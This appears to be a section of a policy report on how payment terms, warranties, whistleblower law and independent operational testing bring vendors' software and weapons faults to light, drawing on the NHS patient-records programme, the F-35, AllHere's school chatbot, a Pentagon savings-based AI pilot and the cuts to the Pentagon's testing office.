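In these cases, there is better evidence that buyers disregarded warnings than that vendors hid faults. This may be partly because auditors can demand a department's files, while a company's messages usually become public only through a court case or public inquiry. Horizon has the most evidence about the vendor's internal views, and also the best evidence that a vendor withheld information. Equally good access to IBM's or Oracle's papers might have shown the same, or might have cleared them.

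The buyer's silence also needs a different remedy from the vendor's. Stronger disclosure duties on IBM would not have prevented the Phoenix failure, because the executives who received the bad news wanted to launch. The news had to reach someone who had the authority to stop the launch and whose career or budget did not depend on it.

### What failures cannot show

All these cases come from a list of disasters, so they are poor evidence of how often early commitment leads to hidden faults. There is no inquiry when a vendor hides a fault that nobody ever finds, or when a government commits early and the system works. Governments also order most custom software before it exists, so nearly every failure and many successes will involve an early commitment.

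Studying only public failures can exaggerate the link between early purchasing and deceit by vendors. Suppose a government makes 100 early purchases and 100 late ones, and vendors hide a serious fault in 20 of each. Independent tests catch most of the hidden faults in the late purchases, so only two of those end in public failure. Early commitment removes those tests, and ten of the early purchases fail publicly. Someone who studies only the failures will find five times as many deceitful vendors among the early purchases, although vendors hid faults equally often in both groups.

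The failures on record could instead understate the problem if early commitment makes vendors hide faults so well that nobody discovers them.

Testing whether early commitments affect how often vendors hide faults requires a comparison group. Liebman and Mahoney's study of year-end spending had one, but it measured how officials rated IT projects, not whether vendors had reported their faults. No published study seems to have compared what vendors knew with what they disclosed under early and late commitments.

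For Horizon, the vendor and the buyer each rated the same faults on dated forms while a large payment depended on the result. A researcher could start by collecting similar records from many contracts and having an outside engineer rate each fault without knowing who was owed what. The researcher could then see whether vendors' ratings drop as the payment date approaches, and whether they drop further when the contract is easier to cancel. This method would still miss faults that the vendor never recorded on a form, such as those in the EPOSS report.

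## Which payment and contract terms bring faults into the open?

ICL Pathway could collect its first stage payment, for installing Horizon, before its first deadline for getting the branch accounts right. Different terms might have rewarded the company for repairing the system, or for admitting its faults sooner. An agency can work out what a payment rewards by asking what event releases the money, who decides that the event has happened, and on what evidence.

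### What each form of payment rewards

Progress payments cover part of a vendor's costs as it incurs them. The Pentagon's usual rate for large companies was 80% of costs until 2020, when it rose to 90% to support suppliers during the pandemic. Auditors can check invoices and timesheets, but these show only that the vendor did some work. Under a fixed-price contract, the payments are advances, so the vendor still pays for repairs that push its costs above the price. If the contract instead reimburses all reasonable costs, the buyer pays for repairs, so the vendor has little financial reason to hide faults or prevent them.

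A milestone payment depends on an agreed event, such as a design review or a delivery. The programme office usually decides whether the event is complete, often after watching a demonstration or reading the vendor's report. A withheld payment is money the buyer keeps until the vendor fixes a known fault, so somebody has to find the fault first. An incentive fee is extra profit for meeting a target. Under payment by results, the vendor earns nothing until the buyer gets an agreed benefit.

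| Form of payment | Who usually judges, and on what evidence | How the vendor of a poor benefits tool could still collect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress payment | Auditors, from cost records | By spending money on development |
| Milestone payment | The programme office, from a demonstration or report | By installing the tool on time |
| Withheld payment | The programme office, from proof of a repair | By fixing the known fault and keeping quiet about others |
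| Incentive fee | Buyer and vendor, often from the vendor's own data | By meeting a target for speed |
| Payment by results | Buyer and vendor, from a count of results | By sorting more claims, if nobody checks a sample |

Most of these forms can reward reliability if the contract includes terms for it. For example, the benefits agency could tie a milestone payment to the independent test on 473 recent claims.

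### When to hold the money back

Suppose a contract is worth $100 million, and the operational test finds a fault that would cost the vendor $40 million to fix. The vendor can't recover what it has already spent, so it compares the cost of the repair with what the agency still owes. If the agency paid $70 million before the test, the vendor would spend $40 million to earn the remaining $30 million, so it would lose $10 million by fixing the fault instead of walking away. If the agency paid only $30 million, the vendor would earn $70 million by fixing the fault, a gain of $30 million after the repair. The vendor gains from the repair only if the agency paid less than $60 million before the test.

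A vendor that walks away may also lose future sales and owe the government money. In the first case, further losses of more than $10 million would be enough to make the vendor stay and do the repair. Lost sales to other agencies could exceed that, but only if those agencies hear about the failure, and GAO found that federal agencies rarely write such lessons down. When the US government ends an ordinary fixed-price contract because the vendor has defaulted, it can demand its progress payments back and charge the vendor the extra cost of buying elsewhere. If the vendor expected to repay a sixth of the $70 million, it would do better to fix the fault. Under a prototype agreement, the government has these rights only if it negotiated for them.

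Withholding payment gives the vendor a reason to fix faults that the test finds, but much less reason to disclose them beforehand. Suppose the vendor learns of a fault before the test, when the agency still owes it $70 million. If the vendor fixes the fault immediately, it has $30 million left after the repair. If it says nothing, it keeps the full $70 million when the test misses the fault, and $30 million when the test finds the fault and the vendor has to repair it anyway.

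| Chance that the test finds the fault | Fix it now | Keep quiet, on average | Extra charge for late discovery that would make fixing it now worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50 | More than 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 38 | More than 10 |
| 95% | 30 | 32 | More than 2.1 |

The extra charge could be a fee for repeating the test or a deduction for delay. A small charge is enough if the test is good, but with a poor test the agency would need one as large as the cost of the repair. A large unpaid balance would then mostly give the vendor an incentive to get a faulty system past the test.

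### Payment on delivery in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) tried strict payment on delivery in one of the largest public IT programmes ever. In 2003 and 2004 the Department of Health awarded four suppliers ten-year contracts for electronic patient records, worth about £5 billion in total. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending, reported in 2006 that the suppliers were paid nothing until their services were delivered and working, according to Digital Health's *NAO gives positive account of NHS CfH*. Digital Health's *Healthy optimism?* reported that the programme had spent £654 million by the end of March 2006, against an expected £1,448 million.

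So the delays showed up quickly in the programme's spending, and the suppliers paid for them. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its contracts to another supplier, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). The Department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after a dispute over who should pay for changes. Fujitsu said the changes were new requirements, while the Department said most of them were needed to make the system fit for purpose.

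These exits left the Department with two suppliers of patient records and a weak bargaining position. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the Department roughly halved the number of acute hospital trusts due to get a system in London and dropped all 1,243 family doctors' practices there, but saved only £73 million out of £1,021 million. CSC had delivered systems to either four or ten of its 97 acute trusts (the report gives both numbers) and to none of its 35 mental health trusts. The Department could not say how much it had paid for each system. Paying in advance weakens a supplier's incentive to deliver. According to UK Parliament's *NHS IT report*, the Department nonetheless paid CSC £200 million in advance in April 2011, and left this payment out of a memorandum to MPs that discussed advance payments.

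CSC's accounts were also an unreliable guide to its progress. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) alleged that CSC realised it would lose money on the NHS contract because it could not meet certain deadlines, then manipulated its accounting to avoid reporting the loss. According to the SEC, CSC based its forecasts on contract changes it was proposing, although NHS officials had repeatedly refused to pay more for less work. It said CSC's finance chief also concealed an arrangement under which the company in effect borrowed from the NHS at a high interest rate to meet its cash targets, and told investors that it was meeting them "the old fashioned hard way". CSC neither admitted nor denied the findings, but paid a $190 million penalty that also covered accounting in Australia and Denmark.

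The case is about deceiving investors. NHS officials knew that CSC was late because they were refusing its requests, and the SEC did not accuse the company of hiding software faults from them. But the case suggests that payment on delivery has the side effect of moving the cost of a fault into the vendor's accounts, where managers with earnings targets may be tempted to hide it. Accenture, however, announced the large losses it faced on the same programme.

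### Payments withheld on the F-35

The Pentagon has bought the F-35, a US fighter jet built by Lockheed Martin, in quantity while still developing and testing it. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new jets because TR-3, an upgrade to their computers and software, was late. Lockheed kept building, and 72 jets piled up at its plants, according to Defense One's *Lockheed has cleared backlog of stored F-35s* (2025). A year later the programme office began accepting jets with cut-down software fit only for training. It held back about $5 million on each jet until the combat version was "qualified and delivered", according to a joint statement quoted by Janes, a defence publisher.

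GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the office had accepted 174 of these jets by May 2025. At $5 million withheld per jet, that comes to $870 million. An F-35 costs very roughly $80 million to $110 million depending on the version, so Lockheed still received about 95% of the money for aircraft that could not fight. Programme officials accepted the jets because they thought it too risky to leave more than 100 of them parked at the company's plants.

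The terms let the office release the money in stages. GAO's examples of the criteria are proof that the weapons work and completion of a new central processor, though a finished processor is only a step toward a jet that can fight. Defense One reported that the office had cut the amount withheld to $1.2 million a jet in early 2025 because Lockheed was making progress. But the same article quotes the office as still holding the "bulk of funds", and GAO still put the figure at about $5 million that September, so it is unclear how much Lockheed had received. *F-35 Lightning II*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports that no combat-capable TR-3 jet had yet reached the US services and that the latest software was unsuitable for operational testing. If the lower figure is right, the programme office released most of the money on signs of progress, before any independent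 test.

Everyone involved already knew about the fault, so the withholding did not bring it to light. The withholding may have helped to get the fault fixed, although Lockheed also wanted to clear its backlog. The company delivered a record 191 jets in 2025, but 93 of them were due in earlier years, according to Bloomberg's *Lockheed's Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat* (2026).

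### Bonuses without the performance

Incentive fees on the F-35 worked worse. GAO found that one contract let Lockheed earn part of its on-time delivery fee for jets up to 60 days late. In 2024 all 110 deliveries were late, by an average of 238 days. When it became clear that Lockheed would miss most of the fee on a later batch, the programme office changed the contract to redirect more than $100 million of the unearned money to Lockheed for software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, hardware and test equipment. Better laboratories may well have addressed a cause of the delays, but a vendor that has received unearned fees as other funding has less reason to deliver on time.

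The fees for keeping jets ready to fly had a different weakness, because they were based on adjusted performance figures. In June 2026 GAO reported that from 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid Lockheed over $114 million in fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts, out of about $269 million available. Each quarter, officials and the company met to adjust the raw figures for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance that the armed services had put off. For the main readiness measure, the adjustments moved Lockheed into a higher fee band in 19 of 39 periods. GAO estimates that Lockheed would have earned about $60 million in total under the raw figures.

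The adjustments appear to have followed the contract, and it is fair to leave out failures that Lockheed did not cause. But Lockheed helped decide what counted, and readiness and supply generally stagnated or got worse over the period. An independent judge could have made the same allowances without a stake in the result.

### What the $1.7 billion bought

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) found that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion by 1 July 2025 for F-35 upkeep under a contract signed in June 2024. Over that time, the jets' readiness rates did not meet the minimum that the armed services required.

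This does not mean that the Pentagon paid $1.7 billion for nothing. Nor did Lockheed break a promise about readiness, because the programme office had left the readiness requirements out of the contract. Officials said that readiness depends partly on things Lockheed does not control, such as shipping delays. That explains why they might not want to hold the company to a single readiness rate, but they left out simpler duties too. The programme's instructions call for a first response within 12 hours to reports of problems that could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, but the contract did not require Lockheed to meet that deadline.

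Officials also had trouble seeing what Lockheed was doing. The contract required the company to give the government access to data on its stock of parts, but the agency that administers the contract did not have that access. Half of the 24 representatives who were supposed to oversee Lockheed's work said that problems with access had prevented them from doing so. A week before the contract was signed, the Pentagon approved a letter that stopped the agency, until the end of 2026, from withholding payment over missing spare-parts data. One official said Lockheed would not have signed the contract without the letter.

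A vendor with no rival can negotiate its way out of terms that would expose its faults, and the threat of losing future sales is weak. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s, subject to approval and funding by Congress (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*). In return, Lockheed will put at least $7 billion of its own money into supporting the programme. That may do more for readiness than the fees did, but it also makes the Pentagon's dependence on the company more explicit.

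### When the vendor runs out of money

A start-up, unlike Lockheed, may no longer exist when the last withheld payment falls due. AllHere, a company in Boston, won a $6 million project to build a chatbot called Ed for students and families in Los Angeles, according to LA School Report. The school system unveiled Ed in March 2024 and took it offline within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). AllHere filed for bankruptcy that August. It listed assets of $2.9 million, less than half the value of the Los Angeles deal, according to Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*.

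In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. As with CSC, the alleged victims were investors, and the charges are not evidence that AllHere hid faults in Ed from the schools. Concerns about the product came from a whistleblower, who feared the chatbot was leaking student data, according to Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud*.

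No payment term works well on a company that is about to close. The company will not be there to collect withheld money, and a customer with a warranty becomes one of its many creditors. Strict payment on delivery would not have saved AllHere, and might have made it close sooner. A buyer can check the company's accounts before signing, or ask for a performance bond, under which an insurer or bank pays if the vendor fails to deliver. The bond also gives the insurer or bank a reason to check the vendor.

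### Paying only for savings

In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI office began testing a form of payment by results with Red Cell Partners, a firm that builds and funds start-ups. The deal is worth up to $100 million in its first year, according to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026). Red Cell pays all the upfront costs. Its companies earn a share of the savings, but only when they can prove that their AI has cut the department's spending. The firm's hypothetical example is an AI "audit agent" that would let the Air Force cancel expensive contracts with consultants.

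If the AI does nothing useful, the Pentagon should lose little money, which is an advantage over most of the purchases described so far. But a system can produce a saving without working well. Suppose the Air Force pays consultants $10 million a year, and they find $15 million in overcharges. An AI agent replaces them and finds only $4 million. The Air Force saves $10 million in fees and pays the vendor a fifth of that, or $2 million, but it misses $11 million in overcharges, so it ends up $3 million worse off. Nobody would notice the missed overcharges without looking for them.

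The parties also have to agree on what the department would have spent otherwise. The Pentagon was already cancelling consulting contracts before the pilot began, so a vendor could claim credit for a cut that was coming anyway. The vendor could also choose the easiest contracts to cut and leave the costs of a bad decision for a later year. Some savings harm people outside the contract. Michigan's unemployment agency could have shown large savings from its fraud system, whose automated accusations were mostly wrong. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon will judge the pilot partly on "mission outcomes", which could guard against some of this, depending largely on who measures them.

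The benefits agency could pay for accuracy directly. Suppose it pays $5 for each of its 200,000 claims a year, or $1 million, and deducts $100 for each claim the tool sorts wrongly. Senior caseworkers estimate the number of errors by checking a random sample of 3,000 claims. At a 2% error rate, the tool makes 4,000 errors and the vendor earns about $600,000. At 5%, the vendor earns nothing. With a 2% error rate, the sample would usually put the payment within about $100,000 of the right amount. Hiding a fault would not raise the vendor's payment, because the caseworkers don't rely on its reports to find errors, but the vendor would still have a reason to dispute what counts as an error.

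### Terms that make it cheaper to own up

A warranty obliges the vendor to repair faults at its own expense for a set period. For the benefits tool, the trigger could be any month in which errors in a random sample exceed the agreed limit. The contract should specify who pays when model drift or a change in the benefit rules causes the errors, or the parties will argue about it later. Because the vendor pays for repairs, a warranty gives it a reason to build a better tool but less reason to report a fault that nobody else has noticed.

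F-35 production shows the opposite arrangement. When a jet does not fully meet its specification, Lockheed asks permission to deliver it anyway, and GAO counted 830 different requests. The government often bears some of the cost of fixing the defects, and in June 2025 the programme requested over $283 million, partly for this purpose. A vendor in that position has little to lose by declaring a fault. But declaring a fault is of limited use if the buyer does not keep track of it, and 475 of the requests were still open, some after 15 years. The programme office's database did not record how risky each fault was or what it would cost to fix.

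A contract can also require the vendor to report faults. Since 2019 a standard US clause has required some suppliers to report counterfeit parts and serious defects within 60 days, but it was written for parts such as bolts and circuit boards and exempts commercial products. An agency buying AI would have to write its own clause. It could require the vendor to report, within ten working days, any type of claim that the tool gets wrong more than 5% of the time. Many vendors build on another company's model, so the clause should also cover faults that the model's supplier has told them about.

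Vendors can penalize themselves by reporting faults, so a duty to report works better with some protection for those that comply promptly. US aviation has offered such protection since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An agency could similarly promise not to cancel a contract over a fault that the vendor reports on time and repairs. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of cancellation from 30% to 5% would lower the vendor's expected cost of reporting a fault from $14 million to $4 million, well below the $12.5 million cost of hiding it. The promise should not cover a fault that the vendor knew about when it signed, or one that it reports just before an independent test would have found it.

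Audit rights let the buyer check whether the vendor is complying. For an AI system, the useful records are error logs, customer complaints, notes on each new version, and all test results, including those from tests the vendor abandoned. Horizon's original contracts let Pathway withhold design documents, and on the F-35 the right to see inventory data existed formally but not in practice. An agency should therefore use its access early and regularly, before there is a dispute.

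### Whistleblowers and the False Claims Act

A contractor's employees often know about a fault long before an auditor could find it. US law protects them from retaliation if they report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager in their own company, among others. An ordinary software fault may not be serious enough to qualify.

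The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a vendor cannot always protect itself by declining to test.

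In the best-known case about a software fault, James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner in Denmark, warned Cisco in 2008 that its video-surveillance software had security flaws that could let an intruder take over the system. Glenn lost his job in 2009 and sued under the Act in 2011. Cisco publicly warned customers in 2013. In 2019 it agreed to pay $8.6 million to settle claims by the federal government and a group of states, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

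The suit produced a settlement, but slowly, and the sum equaled about an hour and a half of Cisco's sales that year. A payment of that size would worry a small vendor much more than a large one. Glenn's experience might also discourage other employees from coming forward, although his share of the settlement was some compensation.

The Act has gaps that careful contracts can narrow. It requires a false claim, so a vendor that never promised a readiness rate or an error rate is hard to sue for missing one. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter. This gives vendors a good reason to report faults in writing, because the government will struggle to sue over a fault if it knew about it and kept paying. An official who accepts a known fault may therefore be giving up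 the government's case.

The Act's own reward for prompt disclosure is modest. A vendor that reports its violation within 30 days of learning the facts, before any case has begun, and cooperates fully may owe double damages instead of triple. That reduction would probably not persuade a vendor to report if it had a good chance of never being caught.

### What vendors object to

These terms raise prices, as vendors say. A vendor that waits 18 months for $70 million, and borrows at 10% a year to cover the gap, pays about $10.5 million in interest. It will try to add that to its bid, along with something for the risk of failing the test. The agency benefits in return, because somebody has to pay for any fault in the system, and a vendor that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. But a large vendor can usually carry this risk more cheaply than a small one.

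Small companies therefore have the stronger complaint. A start-up that borrows at 20% would pay $21 million in interest on the same contract, and it might not find a lender. Heavy legal duties also favour firms that already have compliance lawyers. If such terms drive small bidders away, the agency may be left with one large vendor that can refuse them, as Lockheed did. Harsh terms can drive away large suppliers too, as the NHS found when Accenture left.

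Vendors also object to losing money over events they do not control. An agency can hand over its data late, change its rules or fail to train its staff, and the tool will look worse than it is. The NHS and Fujitsu never agreed on which changes were repairs. A contract can reduce such disputes by setting the test conditions in advance and letting an independent engineer decide which side caused a failure.

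An agency can answer much of the objection about cost by testing sooner. If the independent test comes three months after the vendor finishes the work instead of 18 months after, the interest on $70 million falls from $10.5 million to $1.75 million at 10%, and from $21 million to $3.5 million for the start-up. The agency can also divide the work into smaller deliveries and pay for each one as soon as it passes. It could pay a small company's early development costs as they arise, and make only the later, larger payments depend on the test.

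## What does operational testing find, and what if it comes after the purchase?

Making payment depend on a test protects the buyer only if the test resembles the job. The benefits agency's trial on 473 old claims leaves out the caseworkers who will use the tool and the fraudsters who may learn to word a claim so that it goes straight to payment. To find the problems that arise when people use the tool, the agency has to watch ordinary staff try to do their work with it.

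### How an operational test works

US law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. A system is effective if a unit can complete its missions with it, and suitable if the unit can keep it working, which includes reliability, maintenance and training. Testers also assess whether the system is survivable, meaning it keeps working when an enemy attacks it, including through its software.

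Testers therefore start from a mission, such as finding and destroying a column of vehicles, rather than from the technical specification. They decide beforehand what counts as success. They ask for systems that match the ones the vendor will deliver, because engineers can keep a single prototype working through a trial with attention they couldn't give to thousands of copies. The users are ordinary soldiers with only the standard training. Other troops play the enemy, with jammers, decoys and a team of hackers. Ideally, the same unit also attempts the same missions with its current equipment, which is how the Army learned that soldiers hit fewer targets with its new headset than without it.

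Missions are expensive, so testers have to choose the conditions carefully. Suppose an army is testing an AI system that picks out vehicles in drone video and might do worse at night, in dust, in towns or under jamming. Those four factors give 16 combinations. If the testers fly three missions in each, they have 48 missions, 24 by night and 24 by day. The same 48 also include 24 with jamming and 24 without. That is usually enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 50%, but the testers would miss a fall to 70% more often than not. A test of this size is good for finding large problems in particular conditions, but it can't prove a high success rate, which takes the hundreds of trials calculated earlier.

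DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes testing new F-35 software in stages. Pilots first fly small, tightly controlled events, often with unfinished software, to see what a new feature does. They then join large exercises with other aircraft. Dedicated operational missions normally use the version that squadrons will receive, and vary the number of enemy aircraft and the type of ground defences. No test range can reproduce a war against a major air force, so part of the F-35's main operational test took place in a simulator. Using a simulator has risks, since testers must first show that it behaves like the real aircraft.

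Who the tester reports to matters as much as how the test is designed. Each US military service has its own organisation to run operational tests. For major programmes, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, approves the plans and writes a separate report. Neither body reports to the programme office, whose staff would have to explain a bad result.

### What the tests find

Systems normally reach an operational test after years of developmental testing, so one might expect most of them to pass. DOT&E found otherwise.

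| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

In 2025, DOT&E rated four of the seven systems that fell short of "effective" as partly effective. One year's results are also weak evidence of a trend. If each system still had a 53% chance of being rated effective, four or fewer out of 11 would get that rating about one year in five. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, since a result that low would occur about 6% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed, but the mix of systems changes from year to year.

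Over nine years, about half the systems DOT&E assessed were not fully effective, and about half were not fully suitable. Common problems include immature software, unreliable equipment, poor network connections, weak defences against cyberattack and inadequate training manuals. Few of these would show up in a vendor's demonstration. Most of the systems are large weapons and military networks, so the rates do not apply to a chatbot or a benefits tool, but the types of problem might.

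DOT&E also judges the tests themselves. In 2025 it rated 16 of 26 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. In some cases a service had put the system into use before any operational test, and in others the tested version differed from the one in the field.

### Why the testers are independent

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. A letter from members of Congress to defence secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) traces the decision to two scandals. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun mounted on a tank chassis, had done badly in tests. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5. The defence secretary at the time cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985, after further tests and about $1.8 billion of spending.

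The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, bypassing the officials who buy weapons. By law, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first limited manufacturing run, until the service has completed an initial operational test under a plan the director approved. The director must also have reported on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. The vendor's employees may take part in the test only in roles they would also have in war.

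The law requires the Pentagon to wait for the test report before ordering a weapon in quantity, but it can then place the order immediately, even if testing showed the weapon to be ineffective. The congressional committees that fund the department will already have the report, which is a real deterrent, but a political one. The rule applies only to major programmes, so a licence for a commercial AI model would not normally trigger it.

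### Buying the F-35 during its tests

Concurrency means producing a system in quantity while its development and testing are still under way. A little is unavoidable because testers need aircraft from the production line, but the F-35 program had far more. Production began in 2006, and the main operational test ran from 2018 to September 2023. DOT&E issued its report on the test in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March. Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone* counted more than 990 aircraft already delivered worldwide.

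The F-35's approval for full-rate production changed very little at the factory. Lockheed Martin was already building 156 jets a year, the most it could, and the programme had been running at full rate for years while legally still in "low-rate" production. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) described the milestone as more of a technicality. GAO had warned that the Pentagon would buy about a third of all planned F-35s before reaching it, and blamed the delay largely on trouble developing the simulator.

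At 156 aircraft a year, every extra month of testing adds 13 jets that may need repair. Suppose a fault costs $500,000 per aircraft to correct on the production line and $2 million once the jet is in service. Each month's delay in finding it then adds $19.5 million to the bill. Some repairs cost so much that the owner may never make them. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns against waste, warned that the services could be stuck with jets that were less capable than later ones. The $21 billion refers to the aircraft, not to the cost of upgrading them. POGO also quotes criticism from inside the Pentagon, where Frank Kendall, a former head of acquisition, called this way of buying "acquisition malpractice".

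GAO names concurrency and inadequate knowledge of the design as major causes of the programme's cost growth and delays. The estimated cost of acquiring the fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in 2023. Those figures include inflation and upgrades that nobody had planned in 2001, so only part of the rise is due to concurrency.

The same problem returned with TR-3, the computer upgrade that led the Pentagon to withhold payments. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who then ran the programme, blamed the delay on trying to develop, test and operate the jet all at once, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said his team was using software to make up for immature hardware. By the end of September 2025, testers had not completed any dedicated operational testing of the upgrade. GAO reported that the combat-capable version was expected in 2026, three years late.

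Software for the older jets also had problems. The programme planned three rounds of work on version 30R08 but went through at least 13. In February 2024 the test team stopped operational testing because the software was unstable and had critical faults. The team wrote 17 fault reports on this version in fiscal year 2025, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned features that had worked in earlier versions.

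Concurrency does not necessarily explain everything that is wrong with the F-35. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that the jets could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021 and only 44% in 2025. But an aircraft can sit idle for lack of spare parts or mechanics even if its design was thoroughly tested.

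The Pentagon's decision to keep production going was also defensible. Stopping the line until the operational test ended would have meant about five years without new jets, while skilled workers left and squadrons kept flying older aircraft. Much of the delay came from a simulator, so a halt might have punished the factory for someone else's failure. But the Pentagon could have held production at a genuinely low rate until the results came in. At 50 jets a year, for example, each year of delay would have added 50 aircraft that might need repair, instead of as many as 156.

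Testers and auditors reported the F-35's problems for years, and the Pentagon bought hundreds more jets after receiving those reports, so the case gives little support to the idea that early commitment hides faults. The late testing mainly made the faults expensive to fix and the programme very hard to stop. In *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, POGO complains that the armed services committees had only brief access to the final classified test report, and that full-rate approval followed about a month later. A month's notice could hardly have mattered by then, because there were nearly a thousand aircraft to reconsider.

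### Boats and aircraft that steer themselves

A Pentagon instruction on operational testing in general (DOD, 2024) and a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DOD, 2024) both took effect on 9 December 2024. AI-enabled and autonomous systems need their own procedures partly because good laboratory results may not carry over to the field. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, therefore recommends that testers keep revising what they measure. It also argues that safety rules for tests could reflect the lower risk to life when a vehicle has no crew.

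Two accidents in the summer of 2025 suggest some caution about that second point. During a Navy trial off California, one drone boat stalled and a rival company's boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software rejected commands and went idle during an exercise that May. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

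Anduril is right about that, and a trial in which nothing fails is probably too easy. The concern for procurement is how much the buyer has already ordered. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to boats from BlackSea, one of the companies involved in the collision, which was building dozens a month. If the cause is a software fault, BlackSea may be able to correct every boat with one update, but a weakness in the hull or the steering would mean repairing each boat, as with the F-35.

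The Air Force has set a tight schedule for its uncrewed combat aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build competing prototypes. General Atomics' aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's on 31 October. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026, which ended 11 months after Anduril's first flight. Eleven months is long enough to learn whether an aircraft flies well and can carry weapons, but it is very little time to find out whether an ordinary squadron can fight with it while an enemy jams its links and tries to fool its software.

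There is a case for ordering some aircraft before an operational test. A small first batch would let squadrons work out how to use them, and because they are uncrewed, a crash would not kill anyone on board. The Air Force also buys the mission software separately from the airframe, so it can replace a poor program without scrapping the aircraft. This argument supports an order for a few dozen aircraft, but it weakens with each further order placed before an operational test.

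### Contests before orders

The Pentagon took a different approach to small attack drones. Under its Drone Dominance programme, announced in December 2025, it planned four rounds of buying, each after a contest in which military operators fly the vendors' drones. In the first round, starting in February 2026, up to 12 winners were to share orders for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. In the last round, it planned to buy 150,000 drones from five vendors at about $2,300 each.

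The vendors still strongly expect a purchase because they know a large order is coming. But none of them can count on winning it without performing well in front of soldiers, and a company that does badly can come back with a better drone. A vendor also gains little by hiding a fault that is likely to make its drone miss the target while the buyer watches.

A contest ranks the entrants but doesn't establish how reliable the winner is. If the trials take place in good weather without jamming, the best drone may still perform poorly in battle. A vendor could also enter carefully built samples and deliver worse ones. The Pentagon can check deliveries cheaply by flying drones picked at random from each one. Testing a requirement of 95% reliability takes 59 flights without a failure, which would use up $295,000 worth of drones per vendor at $5,000 each. For 12 vendors, the total is about $3.5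 million, or 2.4% of a $150 million order. Nobody could test the F-35 this way, which is one reason it's easier to base purchases on evidence when systems are cheap and plentiful.

### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and drop any work not required by law. Military Times (2026) reported that GAO found the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Other accounts give different starting figures because they count different things.

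| What the figure counts | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts actually filled, against the new limit | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Staff in early press reports, including 15 military afterwards | 94 | 45 | 52% |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives the figure of 106 filled posts, so 20 of the 126 authorised posts were vacant when the order came. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) leaves 37 of the 126 out of its breakdown, perhaps because some belonged to a directorate that the reorganisation abolished. The lowest percentage comes from press reports that the news aggregator Particle.news summarised in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s weapons-testing watchdog*. Their final figure of 45 includes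 15 military staff, so it is a different count from the 45 authorised civilian posts that DOT&E had by January 2026, after regaining some of those it had lost.

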